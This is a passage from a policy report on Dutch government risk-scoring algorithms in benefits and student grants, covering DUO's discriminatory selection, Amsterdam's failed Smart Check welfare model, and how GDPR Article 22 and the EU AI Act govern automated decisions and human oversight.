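On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Further details come from *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, published on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard. The three children had received €6,000 to €8,000 each under a fixed scheme. The judges held that the benefit rules protect only the parent, but that the Convention on the Rights of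 the Child obliged the state to consider the children's interests too. They called the case exceptional because the recoveries covered eight benefit years and exceeded €200,000, so other children cannot simply rely on the judgment. In December three MPs questioned the government about it (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### A register with gaps

In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. No general law required agencies to fill it in.

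In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, examined nine algorithms used by government agencies. Six failed its basic requirements, for example because the agency had not checked for bias or had weak control over who could change the system. Its 2024 survey, *Focus on AI in central government*, covered 70 organisations that reported 433 AI systems. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of those in use. Some of the systems were harmless office tools or experiments, but an outsider could not use the register to find out which ones judged citizens.

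Agencies can also skip a newer check, a test that a state commission on discrimination and racism designed to help public bodies examine their own work. The national coordinator against discrimination wanted the test to be compulsory, but the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, decided to keep it voluntary, IamExpat reports.

### Students who lived too close to their parents

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more to students who live away from home. For about a decade it ranked them by the risk that they were really living with their parents. The formula used three indicators, giving higher scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education, or had an address near their parents' home. Staff used the ranking to choose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited the address and sometimes questioned neighbours.

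None of the indicators mentioned origin, but students with a migration background are more often in vocational education, and many lodge with relatives near their parents. In 2023 Dutch journalists asked lawyers for accused students about their clients and found that nearly all of those clients had a migration background. An investigation for the education ministry found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without good reason. The minister apologised in March 2024. That November the data protection authority concluded that DUO had never justified its indicators and that the selection was discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

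People took part at every stage, but none of them could notice the pattern. An inspector visiting a student's address could check whether that student lived there, but could not see whom the formula had left out. Removing nationality from a model, as the Benefits division did in 2018, therefore does not prove that the model is fair.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would avoid these faults. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, gives the fullest account. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more errors among those it investigated, and avoid bias against any group.

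The model, called Smart Check, scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of past addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. Applications with high scores went to a member of staff for investigation, so the model did not refuse anyone.

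They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In testing, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The team then gave some cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding errors. It was also biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

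A plausible technical explanation for the failure is that the few thousand old investigations were a small and unrepresentative sample, since officials had picked those people for a reason. A correction that balances errors in that sample may not balance them among new applicants. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had objected from the start to scoring poor people at all, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that objection. Still, the city set tests for the model and stopped when it failed them, whereas the Benefits division used its model for years before anyone outside measured whom it selected.

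### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects since May 2018. Britain loosened the same restriction in 2025. One exception covers decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Dutch implementing Act uses this exception to let agencies automate decisions they need to make to meet a legal duty or carry out a public task. That general permission excludes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. An agency may therefore use software to calculate a benefit from fixed rules, but it needs a separate statute to let a risk score decide a case.

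For years it was unclear whether the article covered a score that one organisation produced and another used. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and by the German court's account a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the effect was serious. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another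 party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

Officials cannot avoid this by signing whatever the software proposes. But the ruling leaves unclear how heavily a decision must rely on a score. A bank that rejects nearly everyone with a low score is clearly covered, but the answer is less clear for an official who departs from the score in a third of cases. The ruling concerned contracts, though its reasoning applies equally well to benefits.

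Software that selects people for a check may affect them even if an official makes the final decision. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined agencies' data to find possible fraud. The court held that a report marking someone as a risk significantly affected that person's private life, even before an official acted on it. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised the government that Article 22 of the GDPR can cover selection tools if selection itself affects people seriously enough.

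### What the reviewer has to be able to do

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so routine approval does not count. In 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on more detailed draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. Under the draft, organisations should consider the reviewer's knowledge, workload and freedom to disagree, and whether the screen steers the reviewer towards accepting the result. They should also have someone in charge check whether the intervention works.

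This covers much of what this report calls real human authority, apart from timing. When the law permits an automated decision, Article 22 generally entitles people to ask for human intervention and contest the result. It does not require a person to review the decision before it takes effect, so an agency with legal permission to automate could cancel a benefit first and review the decision on request.

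The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment can be exempt unless it profiles people.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to stop the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Other provisions require public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before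 using it, and give people a right to an explanation of decisions based on it.

These articles would give Australia's aged care assessors the power they lacked, but only if the tool counted as AI. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would exclude Robodebt's averaging and probably the aged care formula. It also requires that reviewers be able to override results but does not require them to examine each one, so an agency could satisfy much of Article 14 even if its reviewers had no time to use the override.

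The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and others on the same list, according to the National Law Review. The original Act also set a later deadline, August 2030, for high-risk systems that public authorities already used. For now, Dutch benefit claimants have to rely on privacy law, discrimination law and the general duties of Dutch agencies.

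### The rules applied to the old risk model

The European rules treat each step of the old Dutch childcare checks differently.

| Step | Article 22 after SCHUFA | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring parents partly on Dutch citizenship | Does not settle it, but other privacy rules and discrimination law forbid it | Makers must check the data for bias and correct it |
| Holding back a new applicant's money because of a high score | Probably forbidden without a specific statute | Allowed with oversight |
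| Official decides without knowing why the model chose the file | Allowed | Probably a breach, because the official cannot interpret the output |
| Official reclaims the whole benefit over €300 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Automatic label of intent above a set debt | Forbidden if nobody judged the case and no law authorised it | Outside the Act if it is a fixed rule |

The second row is the least certain. New applicants selected for review without human involvement could wait months for their first payment, which is a serious effect on a family with nursery fees to pay. For parents who kept their old benefit in the meantime, selection alone probably had too little effect for Article 22 to apply.

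The third step is harder to challenge under Article 22. Officials never saw the score and did not cut the benefit in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, so it is hard to argue that they drew strongly on the score. The AI Act would help more because it would require that officials be able to find out why a file was flagged, though knowing this might also have made some of them more suspicious.

Neither law would have stopped an official from demanding €10,000 over a missing €300. A person made that decision under a rule that the courts then upheld, so only a change in the rule could have prevented it.
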